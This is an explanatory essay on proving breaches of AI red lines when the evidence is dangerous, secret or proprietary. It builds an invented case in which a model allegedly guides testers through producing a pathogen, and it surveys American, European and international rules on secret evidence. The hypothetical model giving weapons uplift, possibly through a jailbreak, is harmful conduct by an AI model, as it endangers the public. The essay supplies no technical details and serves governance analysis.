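# Proving an AI breach when the evidence is dangerous, secret or proprietary

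## Why some proof of an AI breach cannot be published

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may use it for, that the parties to it have agreed to back with consequences. A breach finding is a formal conclusion by a court, a state, a regulator or an international body that someone has crossed a red line or broken another rule. Some of the best evidence for such a finding is harmful to publish. For example, a transcript in which an AI model explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen proves that the model will explain it, but publishing the transcript would also give readers the instructions.

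Other fields have had versions of this problem for decades. Judges have weighed military secrets, trade panels have handled confidential company data, and weapons inspectors have worked from tips that intelligence agencies would not let them repeat. The problem arose in AI in June 2026, when an order against models made by the company Anthropic rested on evidence the public has not seen.

### Red lines and their enforcement

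The best-known demand for enforceable limits on AI is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

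The organisers distinguish limits on uses, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, from limits on behaviours, such as a ban on deploying systems that will help people develop weapons of mass destruction when asked. They do not endorse any particular limit. They envisage enforcement through a treaty, national regulators with the power to license and punish, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

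Little of that exists. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already called for "agreed red lines" and independent verification (Prothom Alo, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*). President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

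National law is also sparse. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies there has the power to act on its findings. For now, a breach finding against a developer would probably come from a single government or an improvised process, with no settled rules on evidence.

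The wording of a red line affects how much evidence an accuser has to show. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. But the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* acknowledges that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An accuser therefore has to show how detailed the advice was, whether it was correct and what a particular kind of user gained from it, but these details are what make the advice dangerous to publish. A vaguer rule would let the accuser reveal less, but it would also make it easier for the accused to deny a breach.

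The OECD essay proposes that developers prove before release that their systems stay within the limits. The accuser would then have to disclose less, but the problem would remain because a developer's proof would draw on the same hazardous tests.

### An invented case: State A and State B

Suppose States A and B have both accepted a red line against releasing AI models that give weapons uplift. Weapons uplift is how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to make or use a weapon, compared with the tools they already have. State A alleges that a laboratory in State B has released a model that gives such uplift.

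Suppose also that the agreement describes a threat similar to the one in the sample text of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. In this threat, a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make one of the agents that US regulators rank as most dangerous. A model crosses the agreement's threshold if it gives the group expert laboratory advice in a form they can follow.

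State A has three pieces of proof. Its testers bought access to the model and recorded transcripts in which the model guided them through producing a pathogen, including what to do when a step failed. Its intelligence service intercepted a message, sent before the model's release, in which one manager at the laboratory told another that the model had failed an internal safety test. Its regulator holds the laboratory's test results, which the laboratory filed in confidence so that it could sell the model in State A.

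The case needs all three pieces of evidence because each supports a different part of it. The transcripts show what the model wrote, but they do not establish uplift, because a determined novice might have found the same steps with a search engine. The laboratory's results can establish uplift if they compare people working with the model against people working without it. The message helps show whether the laboratory made a mistake or ignored a warning.

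State B could reply that the transcripts are forgeries, or that they come from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards), which the agreement may or may not count as a breach. It could also say that the test results concern an earlier version, or that the instructions do not work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives that last reply some general support. It describes a large gap between using an AI system to describe a dangerous biological design and carrying it out in the lab, especially for people without training. State B might offer any of these replies in bad faith, but any of them might be true, and someone would have to look at the evidence to find out.

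### Dangerous content, company secrets and intelligence sources

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition is broad, and he names a type of hazard for each item in State A's file. A "data hazard" comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "intellectual property hazard" is the risk that a rival firm obtains what a company knows. An "enemy hazard" is the risk that an adversary grows stronger from what it learns. People discussing AI and weapons mostly use "information hazard" to mean dangerous technical content.

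Dangerous content has to be kept from would-be attackers, which in practice means keeping it from the general public. The danger can last for decades, and no owner can remove it by agreeing to publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that researchers who run or publish studies of AI help with weapons may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. There is little point in hiding State A's transcripts from the laboratory, however, because it has the model and could quickly generate the same text. State A can limit the spread of dangerous content by cutting the dangerous passages, showing the full text only to a few specialists, or relying on proxy tasks, which are harmless tests chosen because success at them indicates ability at the dangerous task.

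Cutting passages does not remove all the risk. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which pointing to a potent idea raises the risk even if the details are already public. Attackers can learn where to start from a finding that names the model and the pathogen. Clumsy concealment can have the same effect, since an adversary may infer from the effort that the hidden part is valuable.

Company secrets are easier to handle in one respect, because the harm from disclosure is mainly commercial and falls on an identifiable owner, who can consent to it or accept compensation. A judge can read the laboratory's test results without harming anyone, as long as the results do not reach a competitor. The natural remedy is therefore a duty of confidence backed by penalties.

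The party accused of a breach often owns the secret information and initially decides what counts as secret. Experts at a December 2025 meeting in London described trade secrecy as a structural barrier to challenging AI decisions, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. Companies keep that discretion when their promises to share information are voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's aim to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, subject to confidentiality and "proprietary" considerations. The assessors gave that policy 50 percent for sharing results, noting that the company still decides what to share. A confidentiality rule therefore needs to come with a power to compel companies to produce evidence. Some material also needs protection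 for more than commercial reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, among the industry's most sensitive information. Leaking the weights of a dangerous model would harm the company and let others use the model.

Unlike dangerous or proprietary evidence, secret intelligence must be kept from the accused. The message State A intercepted contains no recipe or commercial secret. But if State B learns that State A read it, State B will look for the tap or the informant, and a date and two names may be enough to find either. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing sources and methods. They propose an international organisation that can analyse and act on the intelligence while protecting it from wide circulation.

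Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to go on site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Secret intelligence can then serve as a lead, and the finding can rest on what the inspectors collect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft AI treaty with commentary, cites a precedent in which the IAEA sought a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence. In the invented case, inspectors would ask the laboratory for its internal safety tests. If they found the failed test, State A could keep the message secret. This depends on State B letting the inspectors in, and a request aimed too precisely at one test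 would suggest that someone had been eavesdropping.

A decision-maker cannot choose a remedy if a government says only that "the evidence is secret." The decision-maker also needs to know whom disclosure would harm and who would inflict that harm.

### The basic tools

Courts and inspectors have a small stock of procedures for evidence they cannot publish. Most real arrangements combine several.

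| Tool | How it works | In State A's case |
|---|---|---|
| In camera review | A judge or panel examines evidence in private, closed to the public | Lawyers for both states argue about the laboratory's test results behind closed doors |
| Ex parte review | One side shows or argues evidence to the decision-maker without the other present | State A presents the intercepted message while State B's lawyers wait outside |
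| Redaction | The publisher of a document removes selected passages first | State A releases the transcripts without quantities or laboratory steps |
| Gist | The accused receives a summary of secret evidence detailed enough to answer the core of the case | State B learns that, on State A's account, managers knew of a failed test before release |
| Cleared panel | Experts authorised to examine secret or hazardous evidence report conclusions to people who cannot see it | Biologists read the full transcripts and report whether the instructions would work |
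| Evidence escrow | A trusted holder keeps the evidence and releases it only under agreed conditions | State A deposits the original recordings when it makes the accusation |

In camera and ex parte review are easily confused because both happen in private. An in camera hearing excludes the public but can include both sides, so it disadvantages the accused very little. Ex parte review excludes the accused, which is a much more serious step. Giving the accused a summary of the evidence, called a gist, reduces the disadvantage. The gist has to be specific enough to answer and vague enough to protect the source, and for some evidence no such wording may exist. Escrow can show that State A did not alter a recording after depositing it, but not that the recording was genuine when deposited.

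### Who has to believe the finding

Keeping the evidence secret denies the accused the chance to answer it. The laboratory could check a transcript against its own server logs, but only if State A discloses the date and the account. The laboratory may also be the only party that would notice an honest error, such as a tester using a copy of the model that somebody else had modified.

The panel deciding the case usually sees the most evidence but may still be unable to judge it well. In an ex parte session, which State B does not attend, the panel hears only the evidence State A selected. If State A ran four thousand conversations and presented the worst five, a lawyer for State B would ask about the rest, but with no such lawyer present the panel has to think of the question itself.

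When the details of a test are withheld, independent experts cannot examine its method. A claim that a model doubled novices' success rate means little unless they know who the novices were, what they had to do and how the comparison group fared. The study of uplift in a real biological laboratory reported that it lacked the statistical power to produce significant results, so readers knew how far to trust it. A closed test can have the same weakness without anyone outside being able to detect it.

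Other states have to decide whether to join in sanctions or keep the model out of their markets. Many have little capacity to test it themselves, which is part of why President Macron told the General Assembly in September 2026 that countries must be able to audit models without depending on a few private companies, as Global Times reported. These states also have reason to question the accuser's motives. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue from nuclear non-proliferation that publicising violations often weakens the rules, because it raises the known rate of cheating and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. Enforcers who understand this publicise selectively. If State A says its proof must stay secret, other governments cannot easily tell whether it is protecting an informant or avoiding a political difficulty.

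The public has the least access to the evidence and may suffer much of the harm, either from a weapon that the finding should have prevented or from sanctions over a breach that never happened. People who cannot read the transcripts can still ask who did, who chose those readers, and whether anyone involved had a reason to dispute the finding.

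## Secret evidence in United States courts, from 1953 to 2026

American courts have two main sets of rules for secret government evidence. In civil suits, the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors offer a substitute for a secret document, such as a summary. If no substitute is fair to the accused and prosecutors still refuse to disclose the document, the Act penalises them.

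### The B-29 crash and the state secrets privilege

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the crew and three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Air Force refused. The trial court ordered it to produce the papers so that the judge could check whether they held secrets. When the Air Force refused again, the court treated negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which still governs the government's privilege to withhold state secrets.

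Under *Reynolds*, only the government can claim or waive the privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter before formally claiming it. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.

A judge who investigates too closely may force out the secret. The justices borrowed a solution from cases in which witnesses refuse to answer questions for fear of incriminating themselves. In those cases, demanding a full explanation would destroy the witness's protection, but always taking the witness's word would invite abuse, so the judge looks at the surrounding circumstances. Similarly, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that a document would expose a secret, the judge should not insist on reading it, even alone in chambers.

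How far the judge probes depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even the most compelling need cannot overcome the privilege. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the widows' need was weak because the Air Force had offered to let them question the survivors about everything except classified matters. Without reading the report, the justices found a reasonable danger that it would reveal military secrets, because the aircraft had gone up to test secret equipment.

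If a privilege claim succeeds, the court excludes the evidence and the suit continues without it where possible. The widows settled for $170,000, about 75 percent of the original award. Other claimants have received nothing. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a report for Congress, explains that courts may dismiss a suit when the claimant cannot make out a case without the secret evidence, when the defendant needs that evidence for a valid defence, or when the evidence is so central that any trial would risk exposing it. In one case, a man alleged that the FBI had refused him a job because of his father's politics. The FBI replied that it had a lawful but secret reason. The judges examined the FBI's claim in private, accepted it and dismissed the suit.

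### What the accident report contained

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the engineers killed, learned online that the government had declassified Air Force accident records, and she ordered those on the crash. According to the Wikipedia article *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash*, the investigators had found that one engine caught fire and another was accidentally feathered, meaning its propeller blades turned edge-on and stopped giving thrust. They did not consider the aircraft safe to fly because it did not comply with two technical orders.

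The papers contained very little about the secret equipment. The Department of Justice acknowledged in its brief, *Herring v. United States*, that they gave no details of it. The Third Circuit's *Herring v. United States* (2005) lists some of what a reader could have learned about the mission: the squadron's name and the need for an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above.

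The families asked the courts to set aside the old settlement, arguing that Air Force officials had lied to obtain the privilege, but they lost. The Third Circuit judges read the original privilege claim as covering the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board, so the officials' sworn statements could be true. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the report had revealed anything sensitive about the mission. They also doubted that anyone could tell, fifty years later, which details would have interested a Soviet spy.

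Fisher argued in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, a statement for a hearing on reform, that the executive branch had misled the courts. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Husayn, aka Zubaydah* (2022), wrote that the report contained no state secrets, "only convincing proof of governmental negligence".

The failure of the fraud claim does not settle whether the widows should have seen the report. A judge who read it in 1950 could probably have blacked out references to the squadron and the mission and released the pages on the engines. Some engineering details may also have been sensitive, but the Department of Justice brief weakens that reason for withholding the whole report. The department wrote that the government knew of no indication that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified at the time.

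### Later uses of the privilege

Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence about his treatment at a secret CIA site in 2002 and 2003. The evidence was for Polish prosecutors investigating whether Polish nationals had been involved. The European Court of Human Rights had concluded in 2015 that the CIA held and tortured him in Poland, but the US government had never confirmed the location.

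In United States v. Zubaydah, the Supreme Court held that a fact can remain a state secret after unofficial sources have made it public. Confirmation by an insider removes the doubt that press reports and foreign judgments leave, and can damage relations with foreign intelligence services, which cooperate on the understanding that the CIA will stay silent. Twelve of Zubaydah's thirteen document requests mentioned Poland, so almost any answer would have confirmed or denied that the CIA had a detention site there. The majority accepted the CIA director's written declaration and ordered Zubaydah's application dismissed.

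Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location was secret but would have let Zubaydah seek evidence about his treatment, with the location removed from it. Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought a judge who doubted the government's claim should examine the basis for it in private.

The ruling also bears on State A's intercepted message. Even if a newspaper had already printed the message, submitting the original would confirm that State A had been listening.

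In *FBI v. Fazaga*, also from 2022, people who alleged unlawful FBI surveillance relied on a statute under which judges examine secret surveillance files in private. An appeals court held that this procedure had replaced the privilege in such cases. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the statute does not mention the privilege and its procedure is for deciding whether surveillance was lawful, whereas the privilege depends on whether disclosure would do harm. The Court did not decide whether the suit had to end. Elsea and Liu observe that the same reasoning would probably apply to other statutes that provide for private review by a judge. A right to have a judge examine the evidence may therefore be less useful than it seems, since the government may still be able to claim the privilege.

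In March 2025, the Trump administration claimed the privilege against a judge's own inquiry. In *J.G.G. v. Trump*, a suit over the deportation of Venezuelans to El Salvador, Judge James Boasberg asked when the deportation flights had taken off and landed, to find out whether officials had disobeyed his order to turn the planes around. The administration refused to answer, although he had offered to receive the answers under seal.

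### The 1980 Act, step by step

In a criminal case, a defendant who knows government secrets, such as a former intelligence officer, can threaten to reveal them at trial even if they have little to do with the charges. This tactic, known as "graymail", may lead the government to drop the case to protect the secrets. But some secrets help the defence, and keeping them out of the trial could lead to an innocent person being convicted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) explains that Congress wrote the Act to give judges a uniform way to deal with both problems.

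Section 4 covers discovery, the stage at which prosecutors hand over material that the defence is entitled to see. With the judge's permission, they may delete classified passages, summarise a document, or admit the facts it would tend to prove. They can make this request ex parte, in a written statement that only the judge reads and that the court must keep under seal for a possible appeal.

Section 5 requires a defendant who expects to disclose classified information to notify the court and the government in writing beforehand. Courts have required the notice to identify the particular information that the defendant reasonably believes the defence needs, so a general warning that secrets may be disclosed is not enough. The judge may bar or limit the use of information that the defendant has not properly described.

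Under section 6, the government can then ask for a hearing on whether the information is admissible. If the Attorney General certifies that a public hearing would risk disclosure, the judge must hold it in camera. Both sides can take part. The judge has to rule before the trial or other proceeding begins and give written reasons for each classified item.

If an item is admissible, the government can still propose replacing it with a summary or a statement admitting relevant facts. The judge must accept the substitute if it will give the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts do not require the substitute to match the original precisely, but they require neutral wording.

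If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block disclosure by filing an affidavit. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the information and must dismiss the indictment, unless dismissal would not serve "the interests of justice". If it would not, the judge chooses another remedy, such as dismissing some of the charges or ruling against the government on the issue the secret concerns. The government can appeal immediately, before it has to disclose anything.

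The Act also lets judges restrict who sees the secrets the government does hand over. Defence lawyers usually need security clearances, and a judge may forbid them to share what they read with their client. Special advocates in some other countries face the same restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) describes a challenge to such an order in a prosecution over the bombings of US embassies in East Africa. The defendant argued that the order denied him the help of his lawyers. An appeals court disagreed, partly because the lawyers could still discuss the relevant facts with him.

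### Moussaoui and the missing witnesses

Prosecutors charged Zacarias Moussaoui with conspiring in the attacks of 11 September 2001. He asked to question captured al-Qaeda members who he believed could show that he had no part in the plot. The government was holding them as intelligence sources and refused to produce them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fourth Circuit appeals court held that the 1980 Act did not itself govern access to these witnesses, but used it as a guide.

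The trial judge, Leonie Brinkema, ordered the government to let the defence question the captives by video. The government instead offered written summaries of what the captives had told interrogators. Brinkema found the summaries inadequate, and the government still refused to produce the witnesses. In 2003 she ruled out the death penalty and barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that Moussaoui was involved in the September 11 attacks, but she did not dismiss the case.

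The Fourth Circuit lifted those sanctions in 2004. It agreed that the captives could give evidence helpful to Moussaoui and that the proposed summaries were inadequate, but thought an adequate substitute was possible. The defence would first choose passages from the interrogation summaries, and prosecutors could then object or ask to add others for context. Moussaoui pleaded guilty in 2005, before any jury had used such a substitute to decide whether he was guilty.

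Letting the defence choose the passages makes it harder for the government to write a slanted summary. But the defence still cannot ask follow-up questions or find out what the interrogators failed to ask. State B would have the same problem with a summary of State A's conversations with the laboratory's model.

### Who bears the cost of secrecy

Under the 1980 Act, a government that will not disclose evidence the defence needs can lose some or all of its case. Under *Reynolds*, the person suing usually bears the loss. The U.S. Supreme Court justified treating criminal and civil cases differently by the government's role in each. A government that prosecutes someone has a duty to see that justice is done, so it would be "unconscionable" for it to withhold material that might help the accused. In a civil suit like the widows', the government is a defendant and can be sued only on terms it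 has agreed to.

The trial judge in *Reynolds* had applied something close to the criminal rule. The government could withhold its report, but it would then lose on the question of negligence. The justices reversed that order, which left the widows to prove negligence without the report.

Secrecy sometimes prevents either side from winning. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the government accused a contractor of breaching a defence contract, and the contractor had a plausible defence that it could not argue without exposing stealth technology. Elsea and Liu recount that the Supreme Court refused to enforce the contract for either party and left both where they had stood before the suit. This prevented the government from winning merely because the contractor could not present its defence, but it still favours whichever party holds the disputed money when the case begins.

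State A is in the prosecutor's position, since it makes the accusation and wants to prove it with secret evidence. In an American criminal court, a prosecutor can use a summary of classified evidence, but cannot show the jury more than the defendant may see. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), the Fourth Circuit held that a trial court was wrong to let jurors read full classified documents when the defendant had seen only redacted versions, although it upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong.

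How often officials insist on secrecy also depends on what they stand to lose by it. Prosecutors who could lose a charge have a reason to declassify a document or write a better summary, while officials defending a civil suit have less reason, because the privilege may win them the case. Gorsuch cited a count of 16 uses of the privilege from 1961 to 1980 and at least 49 from 2001 to 2021. The increase does not prove abuse, since the later period also brought more counter-terrorism litigation, but Gorsuch noted that critics have questioned several of the privilege claims.

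### DJI and the redacted report

Courts also review government departments' security decisions. In the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". Companies on the list cannot contract with the Departments of Defense or Homeland Security. The Secretary of Defense gave DJI a redacted report explaining its January 2025 listing and gave the court the full version ex parte and in camera.

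Both sides agreed that the listing required findings that DJI knowingly received Chinese government assistance through military planning bodies and that it contributed to China's defence industry. Enough of the report was visible to support the finding on assistance. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 national technology centres, and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that such centres enjoy. DJI could read this reasoning and dispute it, arguing that being eligible for benefits did not mean receiving them, but the judges rejected the argument.

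In the redacted version of the report, the section on DJI's contribution to the defence industry was blacked out except for its heading. The district court upheld the finding on that contribution without reading the full report, relying on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from other parts of the redacted version. The D.C. Circuit reversed this part of the judgment on 14 August 2026, because a court may uphold a department's decision only for the reasons the department gave, and the hidden reasons might have been unrelated to the facts the lawyers cited.

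Both courts therefore relied on the redacted report. The appeals judges declined to be the first to read the classified version and sent the case back to the district court. That court may now read the classified version, which could still justify the listing, and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should have some form of access to it.

DJI won little else. The court rejected its claim to a constitutional right to advance notice, because DJI had not shown that the listing broadly shut it out of its business. In June 2026 the Secretary listed DJI again and published new reasons, as an amended law now requires. The court's decision gives a company contesting a security designation, as Anthropic did in its 2026 suits against the Department of War, some protection against a court guessing at hidden reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will see those reasons.

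### What a dispute between states could borrow

If States A and B agreed to let an international panel decide State A's accusation, they could write several of these American rules into the agreement. A minister would have to personally consider each piece of evidence before claiming secrecy for it. The panel would give written reasons for each ruling and keep a sealed record for later review. It would accept a summary of the intercepted message only if State B could answer the summary about as well as the original. If State A blacked out its reasons for a finding, the panel would have to read the hidden text or reject the finding.

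The courts' penalties would be harder to copy. When an American judge dismisses an indictment, prosecutors cannot convict the defendant on it, but State A could ban the laboratory's model or impose sanctions whatever the panel decided. Losing would hurt State A only if it needed support from other governments that trusted the panel.

Relying on security-cleared lawyers would also be difficult between states. An American court can punish a defence lawyer who leaks secrets, and the government can investigate the lawyer before sharing them. State A could do little to a lawyer who took its secrets home to State B, and State B might not trust a lawyer whom State A had vetted.

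The panel also could not force the laboratory to hand over its internal safety tests. But, like the trial judge in *Reynolds*, it could treat a disputed fact as proved against the side that withholds the evidence. The two states could agree to that rule in advance, but it would expose State A to graymail. State B could demand to know exactly how State A obtained the message, arguing that it might be forged, and State A would have to reveal its source or stop using the message as evidence. The panel would need a private hearing like the one in section 6 to decide whether State B needed the answer for its defence, and State A would have to trust the panel enough to take part.

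## European and international courts require a case the accused can answer, 1996 to 2013

European judges let governments use secret evidence against a person, but in serious cases the person must learn enough about the accusation to answer it. They worked out this minimum mostly in cases about people suspected of terrorism.

### Chahal and the advisory panel

In August 1990 the British government detained Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, to deport him to India as a threat to national security. He denied being a threat. Ministers showed the full material behind the claim to an advisory panel that included a Court of Appeal judge, but not to the courts. According to the government, the panel agreed that Chahal should be deported.

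In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Britain had denied Chahal his right to have a court decide whether his detention was lawful. He had no lawyer before the advisory panel that reviewed his case, and he received only an outline of the grounds against him. The Home Secretary was free to ignore the panel's advice and never disclosed it. But the court accepted, by 13 votes to six, that the panel was a safeguard against arbitrary detention, because experienced people had at least checked that there was a case.

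Expert readers can therefore confirm that an accuser has some basis for a charge, but their reading does not replace a hearing. If biologists read State A's transcripts and nobody argued State B's side, State B could make the same complaint as Chahal.

The judges cited Canada as proof that a court could protect intelligence sources and still treat the accused fairly. Amnesty International and other groups had told them that a Canadian judge heard the secret evidence in private. A security-cleared lawyer cross-examined the witnesses in place of the accused, who received a summary of the evidence.

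### What a special advocate may and may not do

Britain responded by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission in 1997. The government gives this court "open" material, which the appellant sees, and "closed" material, which the appellant and his own lawyers do not see. A government law officer appoints a special advocate, a lawyer who reads the closed material and represents the appellant's interests when the court examines it.

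The special advocate can talk to the appellant before reading the closed material, but afterwards needs the court's permission to contact the appellant or his lawyers. In the closed hearings, the advocate may cross-examine government witnesses, argue that the evidence is weak and press the government to disclose more of it.

The restriction on contact has drawn the most criticism. Nine of the thirteen serving special advocates told a parliamentary committee that they could play only a very limited role in closed hearings without effective instructions from the people they represented. The human rights group Justice pointed out that Britain had supposedly modelled its system on a Canadian committee that let the lawyer stay in touch with the appellant even after learning the secrets.

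Mr Justice Ouseley, an English judge who heard such cases, thought that special advocates could usually expose contradictions and unreliable evidence, and point out possible innocent readings of the evidence. But they could not supply an explanation that only the accused knew. A special advocate for the laboratory in State B might notice that two transcripts contradicted each other, but would not know that the laboratory had replaced the model a week before State A's testers recorded them.

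### The gist becomes a requirement

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture at home. Eleven of them complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In February 2009, in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the court examined what the government had told each of the nine who had stayed in detention.

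| Detainees | What the government disclosed | Could they answer the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Detailed allegations, such as meetings with named suspects on specific dates and at specific places | Yes |
| Two | Evidence that one had large sums passing through his bank account and the other had helped to raise money by fraud, but not the evidence linking the money to terrorism | No |
| Two | Mainly a general allegation that they belonged to named extremist groups linked to al-Qaeda | No |

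The judges explained that an allegation can be specific without exposing the evidence behind it. If the government alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can give his special advocate an alibi without knowing who reported him. But if the open case contains only general assertions, a court may not rely on closed material "solely or to a decisive degree".

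The two fundraising cases are the most useful for a dispute about AI. In both, the government disclosed the innocent-looking part of the case and withheld the part that made it terrorism. State A could make the same mistake by disclosing when its testers used the model and how many questions they asked, while keeping secret everything about weapons uplift. An adequate gist must include the kind of task the model helped with and roughly how much better novices did with the model's help.

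Four months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the ruling to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). These orders restricted a suspect's movements and could come close to house arrest. The government argued that a hearing could still be fair without a gist, depending on the facts. Some English judges had gone further, accepting that disclosure was unnecessary if the closed evidence was so strong that no answer could make a difference.

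The nine judges rejected both positions. They held that the suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, however strong the closed evidence is, but does not have to learn the details of the evidence or its sources. Under the American rule on substitutes for classified documents, courts also consider whether the accused can still mount a defence.

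The judges disagreed about how much the rule improves accuracy. Lord Phillips thought that capable judges and special advocates could have kept the risk of unjust results low without it. He still saw good reasons for the rule, because a control order required only reasonable suspicion and a suspect might have an innocent explanation for facts that looked bad. He also thought that secret accusations would cause resentment among suspects' families and friends, and that the public needed to see justice done.

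Lord Hoffmann thought the Strasbourg court's decision was wrong, and agreed with the outcome only because a treaty obliged Britain to follow that decision. In his experience, evidence that seems irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and no procedure can remove every risk of error. His argument is reasonable for judges who have read many terrorism files, but much weaker for a panel reading its first set of AI transcripts, because its members would not yet know which apparently conclusive evidence tends to be refuted.

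### When a summary would expose the source

The British government told the Strasbourg court that an absolute right to disclosure would override other people's right to life and the state's interest in protecting secret sources. Lord Hope, who supported the gist rule, accepted that in some cases the details of an allegation "cannot be separated out from the sources". If only two managers at State B's laboratory discussed the failed safety test, telling State B that managers knew about it would reveal whose messages State A had read.

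A government in this position has to disclose the gist of its evidence or stop relying on it. If it withdraws crucial evidence, the court quashes the order. Lady Hale had said in an earlier case that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they had first thought. But the British government gave up its control orders against AF and another man, AE, rather than disclose more, and a High Court judge quashed the orders in 2010. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two men were dangerous or the cases against them were weak.

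The minimum also depends on what the accused stands to lose. In the UK Supreme Court's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance sued for discrimination. The court let the Home Office defend itself with closed material and did not require it to give him a gist of that material. It considered special advocates a sufficient safeguard and thought it would be worse to make the government pay unmeritorious claims or to have the courts refuse to hear claims.

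Britain has since expanded its use of closed material. The orders that replaced control orders in 2011 also rely on it, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to ordinary civil claims. Under the American state secrets privilege, by contrast, neither side can use the secret evidence.

If State A banned the laboratory's model, it would probably cite *Tariq* and argue that the company stood to lose only sales, not liberty. State B could reply that a public finding of weapons uplift might ruin the company. Neither state would have to follow these rulings unless the European Convention on Human Rights bound it or the AI agreement adopted them.

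### Lubanga and evidence received in confidence

Sometimes the accuser cannot disclose evidence because it belongs to someone else. The International Criminal Court's first trial, of a Congolese militia leader named Thomas Lubanga who was charged with using child soldiers, nearly collapsed for this reason. The prosecutor had collected more than 200 documents, mostly from the United Nations, under a rule that lets him promise confidentiality for material he will use only to find new evidence.

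Some of the documents might have helped Lubanga. The prosecutor could not give them to the defence without the providers' consent, and could not show most of them even to the judges. In June 2008 the judges stayed the trial because they could not tell whether a trial without the documents would be fair.

The appeal judges upheld the stay of Lubanga's trial in October 2008. The providers of the confidential evidence then agreed to let the trial judges read all of it, and the judges lifted the stay in November. The trial opened in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

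The prosecutor had promised secrecy before knowing what the documents would mean for the case. State A could make the same mistake if a friendly intelligence service offered it reports on the laboratory. If one of the reports suggested that the model had passed its safety test, State A would hold evidence that State B needed and have no right to hand it over. State A could avoid this by insisting, before accepting any reports, that the panel's judges be allowed to read them.

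### Kadi and the missing evidence

In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets, as the listing required. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU courts must review such measures even when they carry out a Security Council resolution. It annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets because EU officials had never told him why they imposed it.

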